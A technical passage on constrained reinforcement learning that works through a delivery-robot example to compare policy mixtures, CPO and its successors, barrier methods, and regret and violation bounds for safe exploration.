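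In another experiment, an agent moved continuously in a square with four regions and had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in them, respectively. All 100 test runs met the requirements. The task had no other reward to maximise, so it did not test how close the method comes to the best reward.

### Is a safe average enough?

Mannor and Shimkin themselves illustrate the main objection with a thermostat whose heater always overshoots the desired temperature range and whose cooler always undershoots it. Switching between the two can keep the average temperature within the range even though the actual temperature is never within it.

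Mixtures can make this worse because they use one policy for a whole episode. Suppose an episode is a day of eight deliveries, with a limit of 8 close passes per day on average. A mixture of "always fast" and "always slow" can meet the limit by taking the fast route all day on about one day in four, with 32 close passes on each of those days. A policy that picks the route at random for each delivery can have the same average, but it takes the fast route all day only about once in 65,000 days.

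The designer can avoid whole-day commitments by converting the mixture into a single policy with the same visit frequencies, as *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) points out. The conversion has to average the visit frequencies, because averaging the action probabilities can be dangerous. Suppose one policy crosses the square carefully, while another always takes the slow route but would rush if it were ever in the square. An equal mixture never rushes, but a policy that averages their action probabilities enters the square half the time and rushes on half of those trips. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) makes the general point that a mixture's guarantee does not carry over to a policy averaged this way. In large tasks the visit frequencies are estimates, so even the correct conversion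 may exceed the limit slightly.

A stricter target can limit the temperature at individual moments. Mannor and Shimkin suggest adding a measurement that equals 1 whenever the temperature leaves some wider range and 0 otherwise, and requiring its average to approach zero. The temperature then stays in that range almost all the time. This works only if some policy can achieve it, and it may reduce the reward.

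If the designer already has a safe policy, the agent can mix it with a riskier one in proportions that keep each episode's expected cost within the limit. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses this technique in its proof. The robot's slow route is 1 close pass below the limit and its fast route is 3 above, so the robot may take the fast route at most 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4 of the time. An individual delivery can still have 4 close passes, because the limit applies only to the expected number.

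Storage is a more practical objection. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Policy Efficient Reduction Approach to Convex Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that storing many large networks can take a prohibitive amount of memory, and propose a method that keeps far fewer. This is possible because, with k measurements, any average of policies' outcomes is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them. ApproPO's diversity test used 66 measurements, so 67 policies would have been enough. Each had 8,704 parameters, so storing all 67 would have taken fewer than 600,000 numbers, but storing 67 large networks would be a serious burden.

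State augmentation needs only one network, but the agent must be able to measure its cost in deployment. If the robot's pedestrian sensor fails and reports no close passes, the weight falls and the robot takes the fast route more often. Agents that share a limit must also agree on the weight. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) had up to 1,000 simulated electricity users share their weights with their neighbours. Without this exchange, the users stayed within the grid's capacity only by postponing their demand indefinitely. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues recommend average limits for managing resources where brief spikes are acceptable, which would rule out using them for the robot's close passes.

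Unlike a stored mixture, a running weight can also correct for changes in the environment. Suppose the square becomes busier and each fast trip now has 8 close passes. Each fast trip then raises the weight by 7η and each slow trip lowers it by η, so the robot soon takes the fast route on only one delivery in eight and still averages 1 close pass per delivery. A stored mixture would still use the fast route on one delivery in four, averaging 2 close passes per delivery.

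## How can each policy update be kept close to the limit?

A mixture of policies meets its limit on average, but some of its policies may far exceed it. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO; Achiam et al., 2017) aims to keep every policy used during training within the limit or only slightly over it. To do this, it must predict whether a new policy will meet the limit, using only data from the old policy, and keep the new policy close enough to the old one for the prediction to be accurate.

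### Predicting a policy's cost before using it

The prediction uses advantages. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the expected total future cost if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, minus the expected total if it follows the current policy from the start. A positive cost advantage means the action has a higher expected cost than the current policy's average in that state. If the delivery robot takes the fast route on a quarter of its deliveries, its average cost is 1. The fast route then has a cost advantage of 4 − 1 = 3, and the slow route has one of 0 − 1 = −1. Reward advantages A_R are defined in the same way.

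Sham Kakade and John Langford showed in 2002 that advantages give the exact difference between the totals of two policies. Let x_π(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s under policy π. For a current policy π and a new policy π′,

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = Σ x_π′(s) π′(a | s) A_C(s, a)

The sum runs over all states and actions, and the advantages are those of the current policy. The proof relies on the same cancellation that lets potential-based shaping leave the optimal policy unchanged. On average, an advantage equals the immediate cost, plus the discounted future cost expected from the next state, minus the future cost expected from the current state. When these terms are added up along any path of the new policy, the expected future costs at intermediate states cancel, which leaves the new policy's total cost minus the old policy's.

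Unfortunately, the formula needs the visits x_π′ of the new policy, and the agent cannot count those without running it. CPO puts the old policy's visits in their place:

J_C(π′) ≈ J_C(π) + Σ x_π(s) π′(a | s) A_C(s, a)

This prediction is exact for the robot because every delivery starts at the same junction whatever the policy. An error appears when there are two decisions. Suppose the robot first decides whether to enter the square. If it enters, it then either cuts through the crowd, which has a cost of 4, or goes round it, which has no cost. It currently enters with probability 0.4 and, if it enters, cuts through with probability 0.4, so its expected cost is 4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. The table shows what happens if both probabilities rise, ignoring discounting.

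| New value of both probabilities | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.44 | 0.16 |

The prediction includes the effect of each change separately but leaves out their combined effect, which arises because the robot now both reaches the crowd more often and cuts through more often. At 0.51, the predicted cost is within the limit of 1 but the actual cost is over it. Doubling the change from 0.05 to 0.10 quadruples the error, so the prediction is much more accurate for small changes than for large ones.

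### How large can the error be?

CPO measures the size of a change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In a state s it is

D_KL(s) = Σₐ π′(a | s) log[π′(a | s) / π(a | s)]

The KL divergence between two policies at a state is zero if they choose actions with the same probabilities there, and it grows as those probabilities become more different. The trust region is the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current policy, over the states that the current policy visits, is at most δ. With δ = 0.01, a robot that takes the fast route on 25 per cent of deliveries can move in one update to any share between about 19 and 31 per cent.

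Each CPO update picks the policy in the trust region that maximises the predicted reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit d. Achiam and colleagues bound the prediction error in three steps.

First, the error comes entirely from the difference in how often the two policies visit each state. It is therefore at most the total difference in visits, Σ |x_π′(s) − x_π(s)|, multiplied by ε_C, the largest absolute value of the new policy's average cost advantage in any state.

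Second, the visits can differ by at most 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the average total variation between the policies. The total variation in a state is half the sum of the differences in action probabilities, so it is 0.06 if a robot's probability of choosing one of two actions rises from 25 to 31 per cent. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter under discounting. It appears twice because the policies can choose different actions at any of those steps, and each difference can affect about that many later steps.

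Third, a standard inequality due to Pinsker says that the average total variation is at most √(δ/2). Putting the steps together gives

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

This result holds for any class of policies that contains the current one, including neural networks, if the update problem has a solution and the algorithm solves it exactly. If the current policy is feasible, the same expression with reward advantages limits how far the reward can fall.

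The permitted excess can be so large that the guarantee excludes no policy. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, it is 0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. With a limit of 25, which Gao and colleagues used to test their penalty method, the guarantee is only that the discounted total cost stays below about 165. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a total above 100. Achiam and colleagues used the same δ with γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the permitted excess to about 563 for the same ε_C.

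A smaller trust region would tighten the bound, but reducing the excess to 1 at γ = 0.99 would take a δ of about 0.0000005, twenty thousand times smaller. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost before comparing it with the limit. In theory, this update never exceeds the limit if it starts from a feasible policy. They did not use it because its steps might be very small for discount factors close to 1.

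### Why CPO can still behave well

The bound describes a case in which every extra visit goes to the state where the new policy is most costly relative to the old one. This rarely happens in ordinary tasks. The calculation also makes the bound look too large because it holds ε_C fixed. If the new policy equals the old one, its average advantage is zero in every state, so ε_C usually shrinks along with the step. *CSPO* (2026), a later method of the same family, gives the general pattern for smooth costs, in which the predicted change is proportional to the step size and the error is proportional to its square.

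Errors also do not build up from one update to the next, because the agent measures its cost again each time. In the example with two decisions, a robot that has overshot to 0.51 measures a cost of 1.04. If it then lowers both probabilities equally, by just enough to bring the predicted cost back to 1, the actual cost falls to 1.0004.

But this defence has two gaps. The average KL divergence gives little weight to states that the old policy seldom visits, so the new policy may behave quite differently there. And, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, bounds of this type leave out the error from estimating costs and advantages with a finite number of runs. Suppose every fast trip has exactly 4 close passes. If the robot takes the fast route a quarter of the time, its average cost measured over 100 deliveries will typically be off by about 0.17. Even a perfect update rule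 would therefore sometimes leave the robot over the limit.

### The practical algorithm

Solving the update problem exactly is too expensive for a network with thousands of parameters. Since the steps are small, Achiam and colleagues replace the reward and the cost by straight-line approximations and the KL divergence by a quadratic one. Let g and b be the gradients of reward and cost with respect to the parameters, H the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence, and c = J_C(π) − d the current excess. The algorithm looks for the change Δ in the parameters that solves

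maximise gᵀΔ subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

The trust region is now an ellipsoid, and the limit is a flat plane. If the plane misses the ellipsoid and the current policy is safe, the algorithm can ignore the limit for this update. If the plane misses it and the policy is unsafe, no step inside the trust region can reach the limit, and the algorithm needs a separate recovery step. Otherwise the plane cuts the ellipsoid or touches it, and the solution has the form

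Δ = (1/κ) H⁻¹(g − λb)

Here λ is a penalty weight for the cost, and κ is a second multiplier that sets the length of the step. When the trust region does not restrict the step, the limit alone determines its length. With one limit, λ and κ are the only unknowns, and a formula gives both. To avoid inverting the large matrix H, the algorithm approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of H with vectors.

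The expression g − λb is the gradient of the penalised reward, so CPO uses a penalised reward, as primal-dual methods do. But CPO calculates λ from scratch at every update instead of adjusting the previous value, so λ doesn't build up over past updates and then have to come back down.

Suppose, for example, that the delivery robot starts by taking the fast route on 10 per cent of deliveries, with δ = 0.01. The quadratic trust region lets the share rise to 14, 19 and then 24.8 per cent. The limit does not restrict these updates, so λ is 0. At the next update the limit stops the share at exactly 25 per cent, and λ becomes 1, the weight that balances reward against cost. The share then stays at 25 per cent, so training ends with the randomised policy that solves the robot's problem.

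Real tasks need three further safeguards. The approximations may be wrong even within the trust region, so a backtracking line search shortens the proposed step until sampled estimates of the predicted cost and the KL divergence are within their bounds. If the algorithm needs a recovery step, it ignores reward altogether and takes the step

Δ = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b

which reduces the cost as fast as the trust region allows. A line search follows this step too.

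The third safeguard is a safety margin. In most of their tasks, Achiam and colleagues added the predicted risk over the next 5 or 20 steps to the cost, as they also did in their fixed-penalty test. Unlike potential-based shaping, this makes the problem stricter. The added risk is never negative, so an agent that keeps the enlarged total within the limit also keeps the true total within it.

### Tests against a primal-dual method

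Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two kinds of simulated task, Circle and Gather. In Circle, the running task from their fixed-penalty test, each step outside the safe zone has a cost of 1. No walls mark the zone, so only the cost keeps the agent inside. In Gather, the agent earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The researchers trained a point that moves in a plane and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks, and a simple humanoid only on Circle. The limits were 5 or 10 in Circle, and 0.1 or 0.2 bombs in Gather.

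The competing primal-dual method used the same trust-region steps and line search. It differed only in its penalty weight, which started at zero and followed the classic update. The results are averages over five runs for the point agent and ten for the other agents.

CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in all five tasks, and in the two tasks with the point agent it followed the limit almost exactly. The primal-dual method usually ended with a feasible policy but often over- or undercorrected during training. On Ant-Circle, its policy seemed safe for about 350 updates because the ant could not yet run. Once the ant learned to run, the cost rose faster than the weight could adjust. Starting the weight at 1,000 kept the point agent within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward. CPO generally enforced the limits better without reducing the reward.

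In every task except Point-Gather, these comparisons used the enlarged cost with the safety margin, which is what the algorithms constrained. In a separate test of the true cost, CPO without the margin slightly exceeded the limit in places, and adding the margin compensated for almost all of the remaining error.

The comparison supports recomputing the weight, but only against a fairly simple method. Achiam and colleagues tried two step sizes for the primal-dual weight, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported the better one. Stooke and colleagues published their PID controllers, which damp this kind of overshoot, three years later. CPO also needed tuning of a setting that determines how strongly the cost-advantage estimates discount later observations. For the ant and the humanoid, leaving out this extra discounting made the algorithm overestimate the cost gradient and take unsafe steps, so the researchers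 chose the setting from three candidates.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes CPO as more mathematically structured than PPO-Lagrangian but more complex to implement. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey observe in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that policy optimisation methods often become unstable near the constraint boundary. This is a concern for CPO because an agent that uses its whole allowance spends most of its training near that boundary.

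### Projecting back to the limit

CPO tries to raise reward and meet the limit in a single step, which fails when the current policy is too far over the limit. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits the update in two. The first step maximises predicted reward within the trust region, regardless of the limit. The second moves the result to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. If the robot takes the fast route on 22 per cent of deliveries, the first step raises the share to about 28 per cent and the second lowers it to 25.

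The second step also brings the policy back within the limit, as CPO's recovery step does, but in fewer updates. Suppose the robot starts at 50 per cent. CPO can move only as far as the trust region allows, so it passes through about 43, 36 and 29 per cent before it reaches 25. PCPO gets there in one update, but such a long step may leave the region where the prediction is reliable. This does no harm for the robot with one decision, but with two decisions the prediction could be badly wrong.

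The theory reflects this trade-off. If the current policy is feasible, Yang and colleagues prove the same bound on the excess as for CPO. The reason is that projecting onto a convex set never takes a point further from anything already in the set, so the new policy remains within the trust region around the old one. If the current policy exceeds the limit, δ in the bound becomes

δ + (J_C(π) − d)² / (2bᵀH⁻¹b)

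The added term is the approximate KL divergence of the shortest step back to the limit. For the robot at 50 per cent, this term is 0.125, which makes the square root in the bound about 3.7 times as large. PCPO's guarantee therefore covers unsafe starting policies, but it weakens as the violation grows.

These bounds assume that "nearest" is measured by KL divergence, but the agent can also use the Euclidean distance between parameter vectors. Yang and colleagues show that the two versions converge to different policies at different speeds, depending on the largest and smallest singular values of H. Their analysis assumes a smooth objective and a convex set of feasible parameters, but the set may not be convex when the policy is a neural network.

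PCPO was tested on two robot tasks from the CPO work and two traffic-management tasks with fairness constraints. On average, it had 3.5 times fewer violations than the earlier methods and about 15 per cent more reward. It needs no line search or hand-tuned penalty weight. When there are several limits, it projects the policy onto each in turn.

### Barriers before the limit

*IPO* (2019), short for interior-point policy optimisation, avoids both the plane and the projection. It adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective, which with one limit becomes

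J_R(π) + (1/t) log(d − J_C(π))

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, so the agent's incentive to stay away from the limit grows. The designer sets t, and a larger t makes the barrier matter only very close to the limit. The barrier acts before the cost reaches the limit, unlike a penalty on the excess, which acts only once the cost is above it.

For the robot, the objective is 6 + 4p + (1/t) log(1 − 4p), which is largest at a cost of 1 − 1/t when t is at least 1. With t = 10, the cost is 0.9 and the reward is 6.9, which is 0.1 below the best feasible reward. This matches the guarantee in *IPO* that, with m limits, the barrier lowers the reward by at most m/t, provided that a strictly feasible solution exists. The guarantee applies to the best policy for the barrier objective. It does not bound the violation after any particular update, and a gradient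 step of finite length can still jump past the barrier.

The logarithm is undefined beyond the limit, so a robot that starts at p = 1/2 has no objective to improve. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Hu, Pei and colleagues, 2023) therefore lists a feasible first policy as an assumption of the method. The robot can always begin with the slow route, but finding a safe policy may be a large part of the task for a humanoid that has not learned to walk. When a safe first policy is available, the method has practical appeal because it needs only first-order gradients and handles several limits by adding one barrier for each.

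Milosevic et al. (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, move the barrier from the objective to the measure of distance between policies. In their method, C-TRPO, this distance grows near the limit so that every trust region contains only safe policies. The agent takes shorter steps as it approaches the limit but still maximises the same reward, which removes the bias that left the robot at 0.9. *Embedding Safety into RL* proves that an idealised version with continuous updates converges to the best safe policy, and the practical version takes no more computation than CPO. However, the guarantee of safety throughout training applies only to the ideal update. In experiments, where the algorithm has to estimate the cost, C-TRPO still violated the limit, but by less than common alternatives.

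### Limits on long-run averages

All these methods discount future costs. At γ = 0.99, a collision 500 steps ahead counts less than 1 per cent as much as one now, so a policy can look safe even if it leads to trouble later. For a machine that runs continuously, a limit on the average cost per step may work better.

CPO's bound does not become a bound on average cost as γ approaches 1. Multiplying a discounted total by 1 − γ turns it into a cost per step, but the permitted excess over the limit still contains 1/(1 − γ), which grows to infinity. Agnihotri (2025) explains in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that discounting implicitly controls how much a change of policy can alter the states the agent visits, and the average case lacks that control.

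Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, replace the discount factor with a measure of how quickly the system forgets where it started. They assume that under every policy the agent can get from any state to any other and does not go round in a fixed cycle. The transition probabilities then have one eigenvalue equal to 1. The closer the next-largest, ψ, is to 1, the longer the influence of the starting state lasts. Their bound on the average cost after an update is

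J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2(δ + v²)) · σ · ε_C

where v is the current excess, or zero if there is none, and σ = 1/√(1 − ψ). With a feasible current policy, δ = 0.01, ε_C = 0.1 and ψ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 0.14 per step. CPO's excess of 140 at γ = 0.99 corresponds to 1.4 per step.

The improvement is doubtful, because the lemma behind the constant σ fails in a simple case. Suppose a robot serves two districts and chooses "stay" or "go" at each step. It moves to the other district with probability 0.01 if it chooses "stay" and 0.99 if it chooses "go". If it always chooses "stay", it spends half its time in each district, and ψ is 0.98. If it instead chooses "go" on 1 per cent of its steps in the first district, the share of time it spends there should change by at most 3.5 percentage points according to the lemma, but it drops from 50 to 34 per cent. A constant of 1/(1 − ψ), without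 the square root, would be large enough in this example. It would also raise the permitted excess in the previous calculation to 1.4 per step, the same as CPO's.

The algorithm closely resembles CPO but differs in using advantages relative to the average cost and in its recovery step. That step moves against both the reward gradient and the cost gradient, on the reasoning that less reward tends to mean less violation in the environments tested. The evidence for this change is thin, because one of the two best settings in the tests reproduces CPO's own recovery step.

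Agnihotri and colleagues compared the methods over five runs on Gather, Circle and two traffic tasks, giving CPO and PCPO a discount factor of 0.999. On Ant-Gather, ACPO earned 41 per cent more average reward than CPO and 62 per cent more than PCPO while satisfying the constraint. It violated its limits more on the traffic tasks but still did better than the other methods. The comparison suits a designer who cares about long-run averages, but it scores CPO and PCPO on average reward, which they were not trained to maximise. Agnihotri also covers e-COP, a version for fixed-length episodes.

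### Approaching the limit by degrees

Early in training, an agent may be far over its limit and have only a rough estimate of where the limit lies. Requiring it to get back within the limit immediately can then produce large steps based on poor estimates, while CPO's recovery step ignores reward until the agent is nearly safe. Two recent methods instead require steady progress towards the limit.

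*SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025) addresses tasks in which the limit is zero. Each update combines the direction that most reduces cost with the direction that most increases reward, and it must achieve a fixed fraction of the greatest cost reduction available in the trust region. If that reduction is 0.2 close passes and the fraction is three quarters, the update must lower the predicted cost by 0.15 and can use the rest of the step to increase reward. This is meant to avoid both persistent violations and policies too cautious to complete the task.

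*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) separates what the agent should do from what its network can represent. The algorithm first solves a nonparametric problem, searching for better action probabilities directly, without reference to the network's parameters. The solution is guaranteed to be closer to the feasible set than the current policy, but it may still be outside it. The algorithm then trains the network to imitate this solution and repeats the process.

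Mattick and colleagues prove that incremental systems of this kind converge to the safe set. They report more stable training, especially early on, and even their simplest algorithm matched or beat highly tuned competitors in difficult constrained environments. The network has to imitate each solution accurately, because a large error could undo that round's progress.

Convergence to the safe set differs from CPO's guarantee, which limits the excess after each update, even if only loosely. Suppose a robot starts at 3 close passes per delivery, its limit is 1, and each round halves the excess. Its average would fall to 2, 1.5 and 1.25, and eventually get arbitrarily close to the limit. But with 100 deliveries per round, it would make about 400 more close passes along the way than the limit allows.

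## How much violation must be expected while the agent learns?

CPO's bound covers one update at a time. A separate branch of theory counts every training episode as real and bounds the total harm over all of them. Let K be the number of episodes, π_k the policy used in episode k, and J* the expected reward of the best feasible policy. Three totals matter:

Regret = Σₖ [J* − J_R(π_k)]

Signed violation = Σₖ [J_C(π_k) − d]

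Positive-only violation = Σₖ max(0, J_C(π_k) − d)

Many papers call the signed total "weak" violation and the positive-only total "strong" or "hard" violation. "Hard" here describes only how violations are counted. An algorithm with a small hard violation can still break its limit, so it may enforce only a soft constraint.

The choice of total decides how the delivery robot's four-round cycle looks. The best feasible reward is 7 and the limit is 1.

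| Round | Route | Lost reward | Cost minus limit | Positive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | Slow | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | Slow | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | Fast | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Over 1,000 rounds, the regret is 0, the signed violation is 0 and the positive-only violation is 750. The robot appears to learn perfectly by the first two measures. Regret has the same weakness as signed violation, because an unsafe policy can earn more than J* and so offset the reward lost in cautious rounds.

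Theorists usually want these totals to grow more slowly than K, so that the average per episode shrinks to zero. A typical bound is proportional to √K. Ignoring constants, the bound over a million episodes is 1,000 in total, or 0.001 per episode.

Müller and colleagues point out that a positive-only bound also limits the number of bad episodes. If the total violation is V, at most V/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. With V = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is at most 10,000 of a million episodes. A signed bound gives no such limit, because the robot's cycle satisfies it while being unsafe in every fourth round forever.

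### Optimism and the square root of K

An agent in an unknown environment has to estimate costs and transition probabilities from past episodes. The standard way to act on these estimates is optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent puts an error bar around each estimate and plans as if the true value were at the favourable end. If the true values are that good, the plan works well. If not, the agent collects data where its estimates are poor, which shrinks the error bars.

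Suppose the robot has measured an average cost of 4 on the fast route, with an error bar of ±1. It plans as if the cost were 3, takes the fast route one time in three, and incurs a true cost of 1.33. The excess of 0.33 comes entirely from the error bar. Error bars shrink roughly as 1/√n after n observations, so the excess in episode k is roughly proportional to 1/√k, and the total over K episodes is roughly proportional to √K.

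*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) analyses four optimistic algorithms for problems with finitely many states and actions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, all four have bounds proportional to √K, but the bounds apply to different totals.

| Algorithm | Planning before each episode | What the √K bounds cover |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | A large linear program | Positive-only regret and violation |
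| OptCMDP-bonus | A smaller linear program | Positive-only regret and violation |
| OptDual-CMDP | The best policy for the current penalty weight | Signed regret and violation |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | One improvement step for the current penalty weight | Signed regret and violation |

OptCMDP solves for visit frequencies and also picks the most favourable transition probabilities within the error bars, so it needs an unknown for every combination of state, action, next state and time step. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, that is two million unknowns. OptCMDP-bonus instead subtracts a larger allowance from the costs and needs only 20,000 unknowns, but the part of its bound that does not grow with K is much worse. As long as the error bars are valid, the truly best policy remains feasible in both programs.

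The last two algorithms use a penalty weight instead of linear programs. Efroni and colleagues believe that these algorithms' weaker guarantees reflect how such methods converge, not just a gap in the proof. The robot's cycle supports this view, because the robot exceeds its limit by 3 in every fourth round even though it knows every cost exactly. More data would not help. With the linear programs, the size of the error bars limits the excess in each episode. The difference matters in practice because most algorithms for large problems use penalty weights.

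### Can penalty-weight methods avoid cancellation?

Müller and colleagues gave the first positive answer for an efficient primal-dual method in an unknown environment. In their simulation, the ordinary method kept breaking its limit but still did better on the signed count than their regularised version, so someone comparing the two by that count alone would have picked the wrong method.

The test problem had to be constructed so that reward and safety conflicted. In a purely random problem the two are almost unrelated, so the constraint is easy to satisfy and no oscillation appears. The result shows what can happen when safety requires giving up reward, which is also when a constraint is most needed.

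The two regularisers that make the last iterate converge also bound the positive-only regret and violation, but only by a multiple of K^0.93. Halving the resulting bound on the average per episode takes well over 10,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a √K bound. Müller and colleagues found that the settings used in their proof needed many episodes to show any benefit. They chose the settings for their plots by experiment, and these did better than the theory predicts.

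Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, closed the gap to √K with a different weight update. After each episode, the weight is set to zero if an optimistic estimate puts the latest policy within the limit, and to (H + 1)/ζ otherwise. Here H is the number of steps per episode and ζ is the Slater constant, the safest policy's margin below the limit.

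Because the algorithm sets the weight after seeing the policy, the policy's score is its reward minus a large penalty on any excess. For the robot with an upper weight of 2, the score is

6 + 4p − 2 · max(4p − 1, 0)

This is the penalty on the excess from earlier, and it reaches its highest value, 7, only at p = 1/4. A policy's shortfall from 7 equals the lost reward if the policy is below the limit and the excess cost if it is above. No shortfall is negative, so shortfalls cannot cancel each other, and a bound on their total also bounds both positive-only totals.

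To bound the shortfall, Stradi and colleagues use a policy learner designed for rewards that may change arbitrarily between episodes, so it can handle sudden changes in the weight. Its total score stays within a multiple of √K of what any fixed policy would have scored under the same weights. The best feasible policy would have scored at least 7 in every episode, because a policy within the limit loses nothing to the penalty.

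No algorithm can improve on √K for regret in general, since even unconstrained problems have that lower bound. The method requires the designer to supply ζ. If the designer overestimates it, the upper weight may be too small to deter violations. The regret bound also grows in proportion to 1/ζ, although the violation bound does not.

### Staying within the limit from the first episode

The √K lower bound on violation does not apply if the agent starts with more knowledge. Müller and colleagues explain that the agent needs this knowledge because, without further assumptions, it cannot know that an action is unsafe until someone has tried it.

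*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the agent knows one strictly safe policy and its expected cost. The paper's algorithm, OptPess-LP, remains optimistic about reward but is pessimistic about cost, so it plans as if the cost were at the high end of the error bar. The table shows how this affects the robot's true cost if the average cost of 4 it measured for the fast route is correct.

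| Error bar on either side | Cost if optimistic | Cost if pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.98 |

Both columns approach the limit of 1 as the robots learn. Until then, incomplete knowledge leads the optimistic robot to make more close passes than the limit allows, while the pessimistic robot stays below the limit but loses reward.

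Early on, the error bars may be so wide that every policy looks unsafe. OptPess-LP then repeats the safe policy until a pessimistic estimate of its cost is below the midpoint between its known cost and the limit. After that, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. Because this set may still exclude the best policy, the algorithm adds a larger reward bonus for uncertain actions, so that the agent keeps exploring towards that policy.

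With high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, while regret grows as √K.

The agent must also allow for errors in predicting where its actions lead. Even if it knew the cost of every state exactly, it might visit the costly ones more often than its model predicts. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, found a smaller safety allowance that still covers this error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their regret bound is smaller than that of OptPess-LP by a factor of √(SH), where S is the number of states and H the number of steps. For 100 states and 20 steps, this factor is about 45.

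The regret also depends on how far the known policy stays below the limit. Suppose this margin is m, and a candidate policy might exceed the limit by e. As before, mixing the two keeps the average within the limit, here if the agent follows the known policy for a fraction e/(e + m) of the time. With e = 0.1 and m = 1, that is 9 per cent of the time. With m = 0.01, it is 91 per cent, so the agent learns little about the candidate.

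In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) avoid most of this regret by first learning a safer policy. The known policy keeps the agent within its limit during this search. After on the order of 1/(mζ) episodes, the search finds a policy with a margin of at least ζ/2, which becomes the new fallback. The regret is of order √K/ζ + 1/(mζ), compared with √K/m for the simpler approach. With a million episodes, ζ = 1 and m = 0.01, these expressions give about 1,100 and 100,000 respectively. The method allows rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes but requires the distribution of costs to stay fixed. Zuo and Stradi also prove a matching lower bound, so no safe algorithm can substantially improve how regret depends on m and ζ.

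### When nobody knows a safe policy

Liu and colleagues also consider an agent that knows the cost of some safe policy but not the policy itself. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, adjusts a penalty weight and tightens the cost limit in episode k by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√k. Over K episodes, the tightening adds up to order √K, which is enough to offset the violation caused by optimistic estimates, so the total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts.

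That total is signed, so safe rounds offset unsafe ones and the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The robot's cycle starts with three safe rounds, so its running total never rises above zero, and by this measure it has no violation.

Violation can also be bounded without cancellation. Zuo and Stradi list a 2025 algorithm that needs no safe policy at the start and keeps the positive-only violation to the order of 1/ζ⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound barely grows with K but depends heavily on ζ, and at ζ = 0.1 it is of order 10,000.

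### How many episodes does a good policy take?

A designer who trains in simulation may care less about violations along the way than about how soon the final policy is good enough. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, bound the number of episodes needed to find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best feasible reward. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers are

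SAH³/ε² if the policy's cost may exceed the limit by ε

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it may not exceed the limit at all

For S = 100, A = 10, H = 20, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 1, the first formula gives 8 × 10⁸ episodes and the second gives 3.2 × 10¹¹. A fleet making a million deliveries a day would need a little over two years for the first and almost 900 years for the second.

The factor of H²/ζ² between them, here 400, comes from the margin that the strict version requires. To avoid exceeding the limit at all, the agent must aim for a limit lowered by some Δ. It can meet this lower limit by mixing the best policy with the safest one, giving the safest a share of Δ/ζ. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so mixing lowers the total reward by at most HΔ/ζ. Setting Δ = εζ/(2H), which is 0.0025 in the example, keeps that loss within ε/2. The agent must then estimate its cost to within about 0.0025 instead of 0.1, and the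 number of episodes needed grows with the square of the precision.

A small ζ makes this much harder. If the safest policy stayed only 0.1 below the limit, the strict version would need another hundred times as many episodes.

Neither formula can be improved much. The first matches the lower bound for learning without any constraint, so a limit that may be slightly exceeded makes learning barely harder. The second matches a lower bound for agents that can sample any state and action at will, an easier problem than having to reach them.

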